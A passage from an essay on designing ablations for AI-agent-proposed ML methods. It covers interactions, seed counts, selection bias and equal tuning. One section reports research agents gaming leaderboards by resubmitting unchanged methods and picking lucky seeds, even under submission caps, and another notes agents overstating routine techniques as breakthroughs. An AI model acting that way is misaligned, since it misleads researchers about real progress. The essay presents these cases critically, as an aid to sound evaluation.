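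This is more informative than an order chosen for presentation, since the largest available gain always comes first, but it is still a single path. With the redundant pair, A and B are equally good first steps, so noise decides which is credited with 10 points and which with 1. With the interdependent pair, neither change helps on its own, so whichever comes second is credited with all 11 points.

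### Interactions that come from the score

Components that affect completely different abilities can still interact strongly because of how the score combines the results. The geometric mean in the August alignment study is an extreme example.

Suppose a hypothetical method has three components and is tested on three benchmarks. Each component improves a different benchmark and has no effect on the other two. The method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the headroom on the three benchmarks, so its geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%. Removing any one component returns its benchmark to the baseline, which reduces the geometric mean to zero.

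| Component | Headroom closed on its own benchmark | Leave-one-out effect on the geometric mean | Leave-one-out effect on the ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40 points | 26.7 points |
| B | 80% | 40 points | 26.7 points |
| C | 10% | 40 points | 3.3 points |

Under the geometric mean, removing any one of the three components lowers the score by 40 points, so their effects add up to 120 points in a method that scores 40. Adding any one component alone to the baseline doesn't change the score, because two benchmarks stay at the baseline. Under the ordinary average, each component has the same effect whether it is removed or added, and the effects add up to the method's score of 56.7%. The interaction comes entirely from the formula, since the components and their effects on the model are the same in both columns.

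The rule against damaging general ability works in a similar way. Suppose one component reduces deception but makes the model worse at school mathematics, and a capability-retain anchor prevents the damage. Without the anchor, the evaluator disqualifies the method, so the anchor appears to account for the entire score even though it does nothing about deception. This is a good reason to keep the anchor, but a reader who saw only the leave-one-out effect might recommend it as a way to reduce deception.

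A milder kind of interaction appears whenever a score approaches its maximum. If the baseline answers 50% of questions correctly and each of two components independently eliminates 60% of the remaining errors, either one alone raises the score to 80%, and both together raise it to 92%. The interaction is −18 points when measured by score, but zero when measured by the logarithm of the error rate, because each component eliminates the same share of errors with or without the other.

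A claim that two components have additive effects is therefore unclear unless it specifies the score. When an ablation uses a combined score, it is safest to report each benchmark result and any disqualification separately, then calculate the combined score. The separate results show whether the components affect each other's performance or only appear to interact because of the formula for the combined score.

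### Single edits to embodied agents

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, ran add-one-in tests on agent-proposed designs and published enough scores to check for interactions between components. Embodied agents act in a physical or simulated space, for example by following spoken-style directions through a building. Three automated search procedures (ADAS, AFlow and KDLoop), directed by Claude Opus 4.7, looked for improvements to existing embodied agents. The procedures could edit the agents' prompts, memory, observation processing and connections between modules.

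After the search, Zhou and colleagues froze the selected designs and tested them on episodes that the procedures had not used. They then added each surviving edit alone to the original agent and tested the result on the same episodes. Every figure is an average over three passes. MapGPT and SmartWay are navigation agents, and ExploreEQA explores a building to answer questions about it.

| Agent and search procedure | Effect of each edit alone, in points of success rate | Sum | Full candidate |
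|---|---|---|---|
| MapGPT, KDLoop | Action concept +5.7, stop gate +0.3 | +6.0 | +5.6 |
| MapGPT, AFlow | Elevation deadband +5.2, decision rules −0.2, history tags −3.6 | +1.4 | +6.6 |
| SmartWay, ADAS | Arrival critic +1.0, three-sample vote −7.0 | −6.0 | −9.0 |
| ExploreEQA, KDLoop | Answer prior +2.0, sentinel prompt +1.7, sentinel filter +0.7, letter-max −0.6 | +3.8 | +3.3 |

For MapGPT, one edit in each candidate does nearly as well alone as the whole candidate. Both edits make the agent tolerate small elevation errors, an idea the two procedures found independently. The other MapGPT edits range from −3.6 to +0.3. At least for KDLoop, the candidate clearly has one strong component.

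KDLoop's candidate has only two edits, so its four scores form a complete factorial. The baseline succeeds in 39.4% of episodes, the stop gate alone in 39.7%, the action concept alone in 45.1% and both together in 44.9%. The interaction is −0.5 points, much smaller than the variation between passes. Removing the stop gate from the finished candidate would not lower the success rate and might raise it slightly.

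The action concept combines two changes, elevation tolerance and new descriptions of the agent's heading. AFlow's deadband, which ignores elevation differences below a threshold, produces almost as large a gain without those descriptions. Elevation tolerance therefore probably accounts for most of the gain in both, though the two implementations differ and nobody tested the action concept's two changes separately.

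When Zhou and colleagues test the three edits in AFlow's candidate separately, the effects sum to only 1.4 points, but the full candidate gains 6.6. The decision rules and history tags lower the original agent's score by a total of 3.8 points when added separately. Once the deadband is in place, adding both raises the score by 1.4 points, from 44.6% to 46.0%.

Given the variation between passes, this 5.2-point discrepancy has a standard error of roughly 2.8 points, so an interaction is likely but not established. Zhou and colleagues conclude that edits other than the strongest one contribute little or reduce performance. Their data support this for the original agent, but deleting the history tags from AFlow's candidate on that evidence might lower its score. One more measurement, of the candidate without history tags, would show whether it does.

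SmartWay shows how a harmful component can make a whole bundle worse. The ADAS candidate gained 4.0 points on the episodes used for the search but lost 9.0 on new ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the reversal to the vote, which on its own lowers the success rate by 7.0 points, from 27.7% to 20.7%. The arrival critic raises the rate by 1.0 point when added to the original agent, but lowers it from 20.7% to 18.7% when added to the agent with the vote.

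The interaction is therefore 18.7 − 20.7 − 28.7 + 27.7, or −3.0 points. The critic looks slightly useful in the add-one-in test and slightly harmful in the leave-one-out test. But the standard error of the interaction is also about 3 points, so the change of sign could easily be due to chance. The evidence against the vote is much stronger, because the vote does badly with or without the critic.

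For ExploreEQA, no single edit dominates. The four edits have small effects that add up to about the full candidate's gain, which is consistent with each contributing independently. However, even the full candidate's confidence interval includes zero, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues extended add-one-in to two physical robots. MapGPT succeeded in 24 of 48 episodes with the action concept and 18 without it. Neither of the two edits they tried improved ExploreEQA. These are single runs, and none used a full candidate, so they give some support to elevation tolerance but don't show how the edits combine on a robot.

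### Karpathy's twenty changes to nanochat

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy announced that an agent had improved nanochat, his project for training small language models cheaply. The agent worked for two days on a model of depth 12 and tried about 700 changes. Karpathy said that about 20 of the changes were additive and carried over to a model of depth 24, according to a summary of his post in Latent Space's newsletter *Autoresearch* (2026). These included changes to normalization, regularization, attention, optimizer settings and initial weights.

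If this is strictly true, it is surprising. Changes to an optimizer and to initial weights both affect how quickly a network learns in its first few steps, so one would expect at least some of their effects to overlap.

The project's goal is to train a model that beats GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in as little time as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The comparison uses CORE, an average over 22 tests on which GPT-2 scores 0.2565. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy's own record of the results, gives these figures for the version just before the agent's changes and the version with all of them:

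| | Before the changes | With all the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to beat GPT-2 | 2.02 hours | 1.80 hours |
| Training tokens per parameter | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| Number of runs | 7 | 5 |
| Average CORE score | 0.2571 | 0.2690 |
| Validation loss | 0.71854 | 0.71808 |

This is good evidence that the 20 changes help when applied together. The larger model trains 11% faster, scores higher on CORE and has a slightly lower validation loss. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) also attributes the 11% speedup to the full set. But the leaderboard has no depth-24 results for any change applied alone or removed from the set. Karpathy may have run such tests, but the published results aren't enough to confirm that the effects are additive.

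The agent tested each change at depth 12 as part of its search. The public version of *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) allows five minutes of training per change, but the nanochat run used a private version whose details may have differed. In any such loop, the agent compares each change with the best version so far, which already contains every change it has kept.

The agent's log is thus a cumulative table with about 20 rows. Its gains add up to the total whether or not the changes interact. A change that the agent kept on the second day may help only because of one from the first day, and an early change may have since become redundant. The agent could also have rejected a change that would have worked well later. In a separate public run, the agent began by applying several earlier improvements at once, including a smaller batch size, according to a log it posted for Karpathy. It therefore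 measured the effects of its new changes with those improvements already in place.

"Additive" may mean only that each change still helped when the agent stacked it on the others. The loop provides direct evidence for that weaker claim at depth 12, except for changes it kept by luck. At depth 24, the bundle's success shows that the 20 changes help as a group, but five could be useless, or one mildly harmful, and the total saving could still be 11%.

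Time to beat GPT-2 is also an awkward score for testing additivity. Karpathy's only change to the launch command was to train on 8.4% fewer tokens per parameter, and this accounts for most of the saving. He could shorten the training because the changes made the model improve more per step. To score a single small change, someone would have to find the training length at which the model only just beats GPT-2. Percentage savings also multiply instead of adding, so two changes that each save 10% save 19% together.

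CORE is too noisy to measure the effect of each change. The seven runs before the changes used identical settings and scored between 0.2512 and 0.2677. The average gain from all the changes together, about 0.012, is smaller than that range. If 20 changes contributed equally, each would add about 0.0006. Validation loss varies less, and Karpathy recommends it for comparisons on the same dataset, but the leaderboard doesn't list the loss of the two versions after equally long training.

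A proper test would add each change alone to the old version and remove each one alone from the new version, measuring validation loss at depth 24 with the training length fixed. If the changes were strictly additive, each would have the same effect in both tests, and the 20 effects measured by adding changes to the old version would sum to the improvement from the bundle. Any change whose two effects differ must interact with at least one other.

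Karpathy's earlier work on nanochat gives a reason to run this test at depth 24 instead of relying on the results at depth 12. He had tuned the batch size at depth 12, then found that a model of depth 26 worked better with batches twice as large. The best batch size therefore depends on depth, and the effects of some of the agent's optimizer changes could too.

A second round of *autoresearch* brought the time down from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. In a comment on Hacker News, Karpathy said that the agent had again mostly tuned settings but had also tried new architectural features, some of which helped. The agent made the new changes to a version that already contained the first 20, so the further reduction shows their effect on that version. They might save more or less time on the original nanochat.

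## How many runs an ablation needs, and the bias from selecting the best score

CORE scores from identical nanochat runs vary by more than the gain from all 20 of the agent's changes together. If an experimenter tests a single change by training each version once, the difference in scores will mostly reflect random variation. Averaging over more runs reduces this variation. The number of runs needed depends on how much scores vary between seeds and how small an effect the experimenter wants to detect.

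### Runs per version

Let σ be the standard deviation of scores between seeds, and δ the size of the effect. The experimenter runs the full method *n* times and the ablated method *n* times, then subtracts one average from the other. The standard error of that difference is

standard error = σ × √(2/n)

By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A useless component passes this test by chance one time in 20. The experimenter also wants to detect components that do work, and the usual target is 80% power, which means that the test detects a true effect of δ four times out of five. For this, δ has to exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, making 2.80 in all. Solving for *n* gives

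n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

| Effect to detect | Runs per version | GPU time for both versions, at 30 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 4 hours |
| 1σ | 16 | 16 hours |
| σ/2 | 63 | 63 hours |
| σ/4 | 252 | 252 hours |

The formula assumes the experimenter already knows σ. Estimating σ from the same runs requires slightly more runs: 6, 17 and 64 for the first three rows.

For nanochat, the range of the seven identical runs suggests a σ of about 0.006 on CORE. The whole bundle of changes improved CORE by about 0.012, or 2σ, so a few runs per version are enough to detect it. Detecting a single change that contributes a twentieth of that gain would take roughly 1,600 runs per version.

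With too few runs, an ablation can miss a component's effect or overstate it. Suppose a component improves the score by 1σ and the experimenter runs each version four times. The test detects the improvement only 29% of the time, so the experimenter will most likely report that the component makes no significant difference. When the test does detect it, the estimate is too high, because only differences above about 1.4σ are significant with so few runs. The significant estimates average 1.8σ, nearly twice the true effect.

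A non-significant difference is a poor reason to delete a component unless the confidence interval is narrow. Showing that removing a useless component lowers the score by no more than δ takes about as many runs as detecting an effect of δ.

The estimate of σ is uncertain. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval for σ extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Because the required number of runs depends on σ², a plan based on five pilot runs could be too small by a factor of eight. It is safer to estimate σ from both versions and to follow a rule, written down beforehand, for adding runs if the first batch varies more than expected. Without such a rule, adding runs until a difference becomes significant makes false positives more common.

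A "run" here means everything done to produce one score. The weak-to-strong method with a PGR of 0.93 averages 16 models, so one run of the full method includes training all 16.

### Testing several components

Leave-one-out on a method with eight components requires eight comparisons. If none of the components did anything and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The real chance is somewhat lower because all eight comparisons use the same runs of the full method, but it is still far above 5%.

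The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the comparisons, so each component must be significant at 0.625%. The threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.73 standard errors, and the number of runs needed to detect an effect of 1σ rises from 16 to 26 per version. Nine versions need 234 runs, or 117 GPU-hours at 30 minutes each. For effects of σ/2, the total is over 900 runs.

An experimenter can reduce the total number of runs by running the full method more often than each ablated version, since every comparison uses the full method. With 45 runs of the full method and 18 of each ablated version, the eight comparisons keep the same power, and the total falls to 189.

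Holm's method is another improvement that needs no extra runs. It orders the comparisons from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the component had no effect. The smallest p-value must be at most 5%/8, the next at most 5%/7, and so on until one fails. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and detects at least as many real effects.

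The correction is also a reason to decide in advance which component matters most. A researcher who wants to know only whether the deception method needs its matched true premises can test that component alone at the 5% level. A p-value of 0.03 for the premises is weaker evidence if the researcher tested all eight components and then picked out the premises because of that result.

### When paired seeds help

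Two versions can share some of their luck. If the experimenter trains both with the same seed, an unusually helpful ordering of the data may raise both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes that common part. With a correlation of ρ between the scores of the two versions, the required number of pairs is

n ≈ 16 × (1 − ρ) × (σ/δ)²

If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed. A correlation of 0.75 reduces it from 16 per version to 4, plus one or two because the experimenter has to estimate the spread of the differences. If the correlation is zero, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs.

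Two versions of a method can get different initial weights and data order even when their configuration files list the same seed. Programs often draw all their random numbers from one sequence, so removing a component that uses some of them changes every later draw. Using separate random sequences for data order, initial weights and sampling avoids this.

Pairing works best for components near the end of a method. In the weak-to-strong method, the scores before and after the gradient-free refinement share all the random variation from the warm-up pass. Removing the confidence-weighted resampling changes the training set, so the two models may share little random variation from that point on.

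The winning deception method is probably somewhere in between. According to its mini-paper, which Chen and colleagues reprint, it uses seed 42 and takes its training targets from the model's single most likely answers. The seed therefore mainly affects the order of the examples and the random choices within training. Removing a family of examples changes the order of the rest, so an experimenter should check the correlation in a few pairs before relying on it, and should use new seeds because seed 42 produced the winning score.

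### Changing several components in each run

Leave-one-out ablation uses runs inefficiently because each ablated run provides information about only one component. A fractional factorial design changes several components in each run and uses every run to estimate every effect.

Take a method with seven components and a budget of 16 runs. Leave-one-out has eight versions, so each gets two runs. A fractional factorial instead uses 16 of the 128 possible combinations, one run each. To construct it, the experimenter lists all 16 combinations of components A to D, then adds the other three by rule:

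- Include E when an odd number of A, B and C are present.
- Include F when an odd number of B, C and D are present.
- Include G when an odd number of A, C and D are present.

Each component is then present in eight runs and absent in eight. Within each group of eight, each of the other components is present in four runs, so their effects cancel out when the two groups are compared. The 16 combinations include both the baseline and the full method.

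| | Leave-one-out | Fractional factorial |
|---|---|---|
| Runs behind each effect | 2 with the component, 2 without | 8 with the component, 8 without |
| Variance of each estimate | σ² | σ²/4 |
| Smallest effect with 80% power | 2.8σ | 1.4σ |
| Runs needed to match the factorial | 64 | 16 |

This efficiency depends on the assumption that certain three-way interactions are small, because the design cannot distinguish them from the effects of individual components. The design also combines the two-way interactions in groups of three. If one group shows a large effect, the experimenter needs more runs to find out which pair of components is responsible.

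Even when these assumptions hold, the factorial estimates a component's average effect across many partial methods, whereas leave-one-out measures the effect of removing it from the finished method. Two redundant filters could each have an average effect of 5.5 points even though deleting one from the finished method would lower the score by only 1 point.

Some combinations may also be impossible or useless. The truth probe in the weak-to-strong method does nothing without resampling, so half of the runs that include the probe would give no information about it. One solution is to leave the probe out of the factorial and test it separately, with resampling in place.

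The geometric mean used in the August study would cause a worse problem. If three components are each needed to raise a different benchmark above the baseline, only two of the 16 runs include all three, and the other 14 score zero. The experimenter would have to analyse the headroom closed on each benchmark instead.

A factorial design is probably most useful for screening. It can identify the two or three components with large effects, or a pair that seems to interact, and the experimenter can then use the remaining runs for leave-one-out tests of those components.

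### The best of 150 scores

None of these designs gives a fair answer if the full method's score comes straight from the leaderboard, because selection bias has raised it.

Suppose an agent tests 150 methods that are all equally good. Their scores differ only by chance, and on average the highest is about 2.6σ above the true value. This bias grows slowly with the number of methods, from about 1.5σ for the best of 10 to 2.2σ for the best of 50 and 3.2σ for the best of 1,000.

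Now suppose σ is 3 points, the winning method's true score is 60, and none of its eight components does anything. The leaderboard shows about 68. An experimenter removes each component in turn, runs each ablated version once, and gets scores around 60, so every component appears to be worth about eight points.

This happens about 95% of the time. All 158 scores, 150 from the search and eight from the ablation, come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and the chance that the highest comes from the search is 150/158. When it does, all eight useless components look useful. Running each ablated version 16 times would make the problem worse, because the averages would settle near 60 and the false eight-point effects would look more certain.

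The remedy is to rerun the full method on new seeds before removing anything, and to use only those new runs in the ablation. Including the original score as one of four runs would leave a quarter of the bias, about 0.65σ, which is larger than many of the effects an ablation is meant to detect. The drop from the leaderboard score to the new average is also worth reporting, because it estimates how much of the original score was luck.

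Methods in a real search are not equally good, and this reduces the bias. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the luck in the highest of 150 scores is on average

bias ≈ 2.6 × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

The bias is 1.8σ when τ equals σ, and 0.8σ when τ is three times σ. But a leaderboard may contain many similar entries near the top, because agents copy the leader's code and make small changes. Choosing among these entries is almost like choosing among equally good methods, so the bias can still be large.

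Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each winning score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150. This bias also affects their comparison with human researchers, whose ideas they trained with three seeds each. The best human score for a failure is also the highest of several, but there were only 30 human ideas across seven failures. Selection therefore favours the agents, and some of their lead may be luck.

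Luck clearly does not explain all of the winners' success, however. On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, which was not used to choose it. For tests on larger models and in simulated conversations, Chen and colleagues instead picked the leading method with the highest held-out score. They note that this makes the held-out benchmark a validation set for that choice. The independent test is then Petri, an automated audit that grades a model's behaviour in adversarial conversations.

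They also ran Petri on methods from different parts of two leaderboards. On deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The difference between the two methods is well within the audit's error. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5, and the winner 2.1. In both cases, the middle method achieved nearly all of the improvement.

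Selection bias would produce this pattern, since a lucky benchmark score would not carry over to an audit. Chen and colleagues offer other explanations: the benchmarks may stop measuring anything relevant beyond a certain point, such small models may be unable to become much safer, or safety may still be improving, but too slowly for four methods per failure to show it. Under any of these explanations, the components that separate the winner from a middling method may affect the leaderboard score without affecting behaviour in the audit, so it is worth measuring both in an ablation.

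### Resubmission and seed picking

A search can produce selection bias by accident, but agents also create it on purpose. Of the 1,601 methods in the August study, Chen and colleagues flagged 39 for cheating, and 26 of those were unchanged methods that an agent had resubmitted hoping for a higher score. One agent called the process "a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that resubmitting was rational.

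The best of five scores for the same method is on average 1.2 standard deviations above its true value, and the best of ten is 1.5 above. An agent can therefore raise its best score by rerunning a method without improving it, and a leaderboard that keeps the highest score records the gain as progress. Only one of the 39 flagged methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues excluded the flagged methods, and none became a reported winner.

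In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent trained models with many seeds, used the one with the best score to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. They found that capping submissions stopped such behaviour only when the cap was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of search. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and did the same things.

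The two practices need different checks. When an agent resubmits the same trained model, only the scoring varies, for example because a language model grades the answers slightly differently each time. Scoring the same weights several more times is enough to show how much of the best score was luck. When an agent picks the best seed, the chosen model may really be better than those trained with other seeds. A user who only wants that model can keep it after testing it on fresh data, but its advantage over the other seeds isn't evidence for the training method.

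If the full method starts from a model that an agent selected in an earlier generation, changing the seed of only the last training step doesn't remove the effect of lucky seeds picked earlier. To remove it, the experimenter has to repeat every generation from the original model. The inherited model is also a separate component of the method.

Keeping every submission on record, including repeats of the same code, therefore helps prepare for an ablation. The number of attempts shows roughly how large the selection bias is, and repeated scores from an unchanged method give an estimate of σ without extra runs, provided the record contains all of them and not just the highest.

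### Replicating a whole search

The same arithmetic applies when researchers remove part of the research system instead of part of a method, but each run is then a complete search. The 150 methods in one search count together as one run, because the agents read one another's results and build on the same early successes.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of their own harness and repeated the search for methods against sycophancy. They compared the best score among the first 150 methods in each condition:

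| Resources available to the agents | Best headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| No shared forum | 17.1% |
| No internet, but a saved literature review | 29.4% |
| No internet and no literature review | 20.7% |

Each condition's result comes from a single search. Taken at face value, the forum adds 6.2 points and internet access subtracts 6.1. Chen and colleagues report that repeating a condition changed the results by more than the gaps between conditions, so they call the ordering suggestive. If the standard deviation between searches were six points, detecting a six-point effect would take 16 searches per condition. Training the 150 methods in each search would use 75 GPU-hours, so comparing two conditions would take 2,400 GPU-hours.

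Some of their other comparisons have more runs. To test whether agents benefit from starting with a human idea, they ran 30 searches with one and 30 without, across seven alignment failures, and found similar performance. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, they compared teams that started with no human ideas, one or five, running seven searches per condition, and again found no benefit. Seven searches per condition give 80% power only for effects of about 1.5σ or larger, so the jailbreak experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The first comparison is more informative because 30 searches per condition can detect effects of about 0.7σ.

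*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how repeated searches can change how an ablation is interpreted. AlphaLab is a research-agent system that studies a dataset, builds a way to evaluate solutions and runs experiments. One of its tasks was to train a language model with under 100 million parameters in 20 minutes on one GPU. The score is validation bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better. Each search had a budget of 50 experiments.

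The main search, using GPT-5.2, reached 0.9697. When Hogan and colleagues removed the playbook, a document in which the system records what has worked and what has failed, the result was 0.9941, which they describe as 2.5% worse. But they also repeated the experimental phase of the full system four more times, and the five results were 0.964, 0.970, 1.006, 1.011 and 1.020. Their average is 0.994, the same as without the playbook.

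The playbook's apparent benefit therefore comes entirely from comparing the ablation with one of the two best runs. The playbook may still help, since a single search without it is weak evidence either way. Detecting a benefit of 0.024, about one standard deviation, would take 16 searches with the playbook and 16 without. At the $150 to $200 per search that Hogan and colleagues give, the model calls would cost about $4,800 to $6,400, not including the GPUs.

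Removing the initial study of the data had a larger effect. Without it, the search reached only 1.0908, almost four standard deviations above the average of the five repetitions. Allowing for the uncertainty in an estimate from five runs, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 3% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the data study helps. However, 3% is probably too low, because all five repetitions started from the same data study and so don't show how much results would vary if the system repeated it.

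A simpler alternative, a loop modelled on Karpathy's *autoresearch*, reached 1.020 in its only search. All five AlphaLab results match or beat that score, which Hogan and colleagues take as a sign that AlphaLab's advantage is robust. But if the two systems were equally good, the simple loop would still have a one-in-six chance of finishing last among the six searches.

*YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) had enough runs to show that components matter, but not which one matters most. YouRA is a system that takes a research topic and produces a paper. Like the harness ablation, this study tests parts of the research system, not parts of a method the system proposed. Woo and colleagues removed four components in turn and had each version write papers on ten tasks, with three language models doing the research. Four other language models graded every paper from 1 to 10.

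This gives 30 matched pairs for each component, with the same task and research model in each pair and only the component changed. As with seeds, pairing works because a hard task lowers both scores. To test each average drop, Woo and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of the 30 differences 100,000 times and counted how often the resulting average was at least as large as the observed average. They then applied Holm's correction.

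| Component removed | Average drop | Corrected p-value | Pairs in which the full system was better, worse, tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to external tools | 1.13 | under 0.001 | 20, 5, 5 |
| Shared record of hypotheses and evidence | 1.13 | 0.004 | 22, 8, 0 |
| Separate controller that chooses the next step | 1.12 | 0.003 | 22, 6, 2 |
| Redesign after failures | 0.87 | 0.007 | 17, 11, 2 |

All four drops are significant. The evidence is weakest for redesign after failures, where the full system did worse in 11 of the 30 pairs. The drop for that component is not significant in a test that counts only wins and losses (p = 0.345), so the average drop depends on a smaller number of large drops.

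The pairs are also less independent than 30 separate experiments. The same ten tasks appear three times, and the drops vary with the research model. Removing the controller lowers the score by 1.82 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 0.35 with the newer Sonnet 4.6. All four comparisons also use the same 30 papers from the full system, so if those papers happened to be unusually good, all four components would look more important than they are.

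That shared luck cancels when one removal is compared with another, but the largest difference between removals is only 0.27 points, and none of the six comparisons is close to significant after correction. Judging from the reported p-values, ranking tool access above redesign with 80% power would take about 125 pairs, or 190 with a Bonferroni correction for all six comparisons. The other three components differ by only 0.01 points, which is too little to rank them with any realistic number of papers.

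## Separating the proposed idea from tuning, compute and data

Rerunning a method on new seeds can rule out luck, but a repeatable improvement can still come from something other than the agent's main idea. While testing an idea, an agent often adjusts the learning rate, trains for longer, speeds up the code, averages several models or switches to a stronger pretrained one. Any of these changes might have improved the baseline just as much. To find out whether the idea itself helps, an experimenter has to make the same changes to the baseline.

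### How incidental changes enter a method

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave coding agents 20 published benchmarks from fields such as chemistry, ecology and astronomy. The agents started from the best published model for each benchmark and had 12 hours on eight H200 GPUs to improve it. An agent that found in the first hour that a new activation function helped would often spend the rest of the run tuning seeds and learning rates around it, giving the new function about 11 hours of tuning that the original did not get.

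Suppose scores vary between reasonable settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the new activation function makes no difference. The best of 50 settings will score about 4.5 points above a typical one on average, so an agent that tunes only the new version will appear to have gained about 4.5 points from the activation function. Rerunning with new seeds won't remove this gain, because the chosen settings really do score higher. In practice, the original version has usually had some tuning already, which makes the advantage smaller.

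Other changes in the same study were larger than a learning rate:

- On Mars-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced one standard object detector, RetinaNet, with another, Faster R-CNN. Precision at detecting cone-shaped landforms rose from 16.5 to 30.4.
- On CarbonGlobe, a carbon forecasting benchmark, it averaged 14 models that together took about 49 GPU-hours to train. A single run of the published baseline takes 4.5.
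- On PFDelta, which concerns power grids, it added a term to the training loss, but also changed the weight of an existing term and the learning-rate schedule.

An agent's account of its method doesn't reliably show which change is the proposed idea. Zhong and colleagues found that agents routinely present established techniques as creative, and that Claude Code repeatedly treated cosine learning-rate schedules as a breakthrough, although they had been standard for years. The experimenter therefore has to decide which components are the idea and which are incidental, preferably before running any tests.

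### Giving the baseline the agent's settings

PFDelta is a good example of the simplest control. The agent reduced the benchmark's error measure, which captures how badly a prediction violates the physics of the grid, by 64.4%. Its main idea was to add a squared version of this measure to the training loss. It also raised the weight of the ordinary prediction error from 0.1 to 0.3 and switched to a cosine schedule with warmup. Four versions would separate the idea from the other two changes:

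| | Published settings | Agent's weight and schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Published loss | Baseline | Baseline with incidental settings |
| Loss with the new term | Idea alone | Full method |

The difference between the two versions in the top row is the improvement from the settings alone, which doesn't require the idea. The difference between the two in the right-hand column is what the new term adds once those settings are in place. Leaderboards compare only the baseline with the full method, so they show the sum of these two differences.

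Settings chosen for the full method may not suit the simpler baseline, just as they may not suit the method with a component removed. If the baseline gets worse with the agent's settings, it still needs its own tuning before the comparison.

### Equal tuning

To equalize tuning, the experimenter gives the baseline and the agent's method the same number of trials and the same tuning procedure, chooses settings on the same validation data, and reruns the chosen settings on new seeds. The count for the agent's method should include every trial that influenced its settings, not just the final sweep. If that number is too large to match, the experimenter can plot each method's best score against the number of trials. If the baseline stopped improving after 30 trials, another 120 are probably unnecessary.

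An agent's logs may contain no tuned baseline. Zhong and colleagues wrote extra instructions that raised Claude Opus's average improvement from 10.4% to 20.1%. These instructions forbid the agent from tuning the baseline, running it on several seeds or averaging several copies of it. This is a sensible way to pursue a higher score, but whoever runs the ablation must then do all of the work on the baseline.

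Tuning was also unequal in the August alignment study's comparison of agents with human researchers. The agents could revise their proposals after seeing a score and the researchers could not, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as direct. The searches that began with a human idea come closer to a fair comparison. In these, the agents first had to implement the human's method faithfully, then could tune it, extend it or abandon it for something that clearly worked better. These searches did about as well as the others, so the agents' lead over the original human proposals probably comes more from repeated attempts than from better starting ideas, although some searches may have ended far from the human idea.

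Agents can also tune too little. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee et al., 2026) found that agents working on tabular data often stopped after a few working solutions, with much of their budget unused. If an experimenter then tuned only the baseline, a useful idea could look worthless.

Au and colleagues added tuning guidance to one such system, AIDE, and reported better scores on seven of nine prediction tasks. The largest gains seem to have come from AIDE failing less often, rather than from better predictions in the runs that succeeded. On a task called S5E8, only six of ten baseline runs produced a valid submission, and these averaged 0.969. If the four failures count as zero, the average falls to 0.581. Adding the largest reported gain, 0.388, brings it back to 0.969. The same calculation reproduces the gain of 0.218 on another task, S5E12.

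### Equal compute and equal data

Equal compute can mean the same amount of training data processed, the same training time or the same compute per prediction, and a method can match its baseline on one of these but use far more on another. The weak-to-strong method with a PGR of 0.93 averages 16 models, so a fair comparison would average 16 models from plain training on the teacher's labels. The compute used to train the 14-model ensemble on CarbonGlobe would be enough for about 11 runs of the published baseline.

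A better score does not always come from more compute. With the extra instructions, the agent replaced its CarbonGlobe ensemble with eight models of a different design, which together took under six GPU-hours to train. The reduction in error rose from 14.7% to 35.3%, and the new ensemble made predictions roughly 500 times faster than the baseline. But on some image benchmarks, larger models, ensembles and repeated predictions on altered copies of each image made inference more than ten times slower. A baseline given the same inference compute could also use repeated predictions.

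A method that switches to a stronger pretrained model also gains the data used to pretrain that model. Running the old recipe on the new model controls for this. The August study's rules on training time, target model and data remove most differences in training compute and base model, but not differences in tuning.

### Earlier critiques in machine learning

Researchers were crediting the wrong components long before agents began proposing methods. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) reexamined several years of reported progress in language modelling, using large-scale automatic tuning on both the newer architectures and the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s. One of the newer architectures had come from an automated search. With proper regularization, the LSTM beat the newer models and set records on two standard datasets,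 Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2. Earlier researchers had credited the new architectures with improvements that came from how well each model was tuned and regularized.

The same year, Henderson and colleagues examined reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), they tested four popular algorithms, including TRPO and PPO, on simulated movement tasks while varying the codebase, network size, activation function and reward scale. These choices could change performance dramatically, and their effects differed between algorithms and tasks. Two implementations of the same algorithm may therefore differ as much as two algorithms, even without seed noise. Incomplete reporting made the problem worse. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*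 (2017) describes how papers that left out hyperparameters reported different baseline results for the same algorithm, so a new method's apparent advantage depended on which baseline it was compared with.

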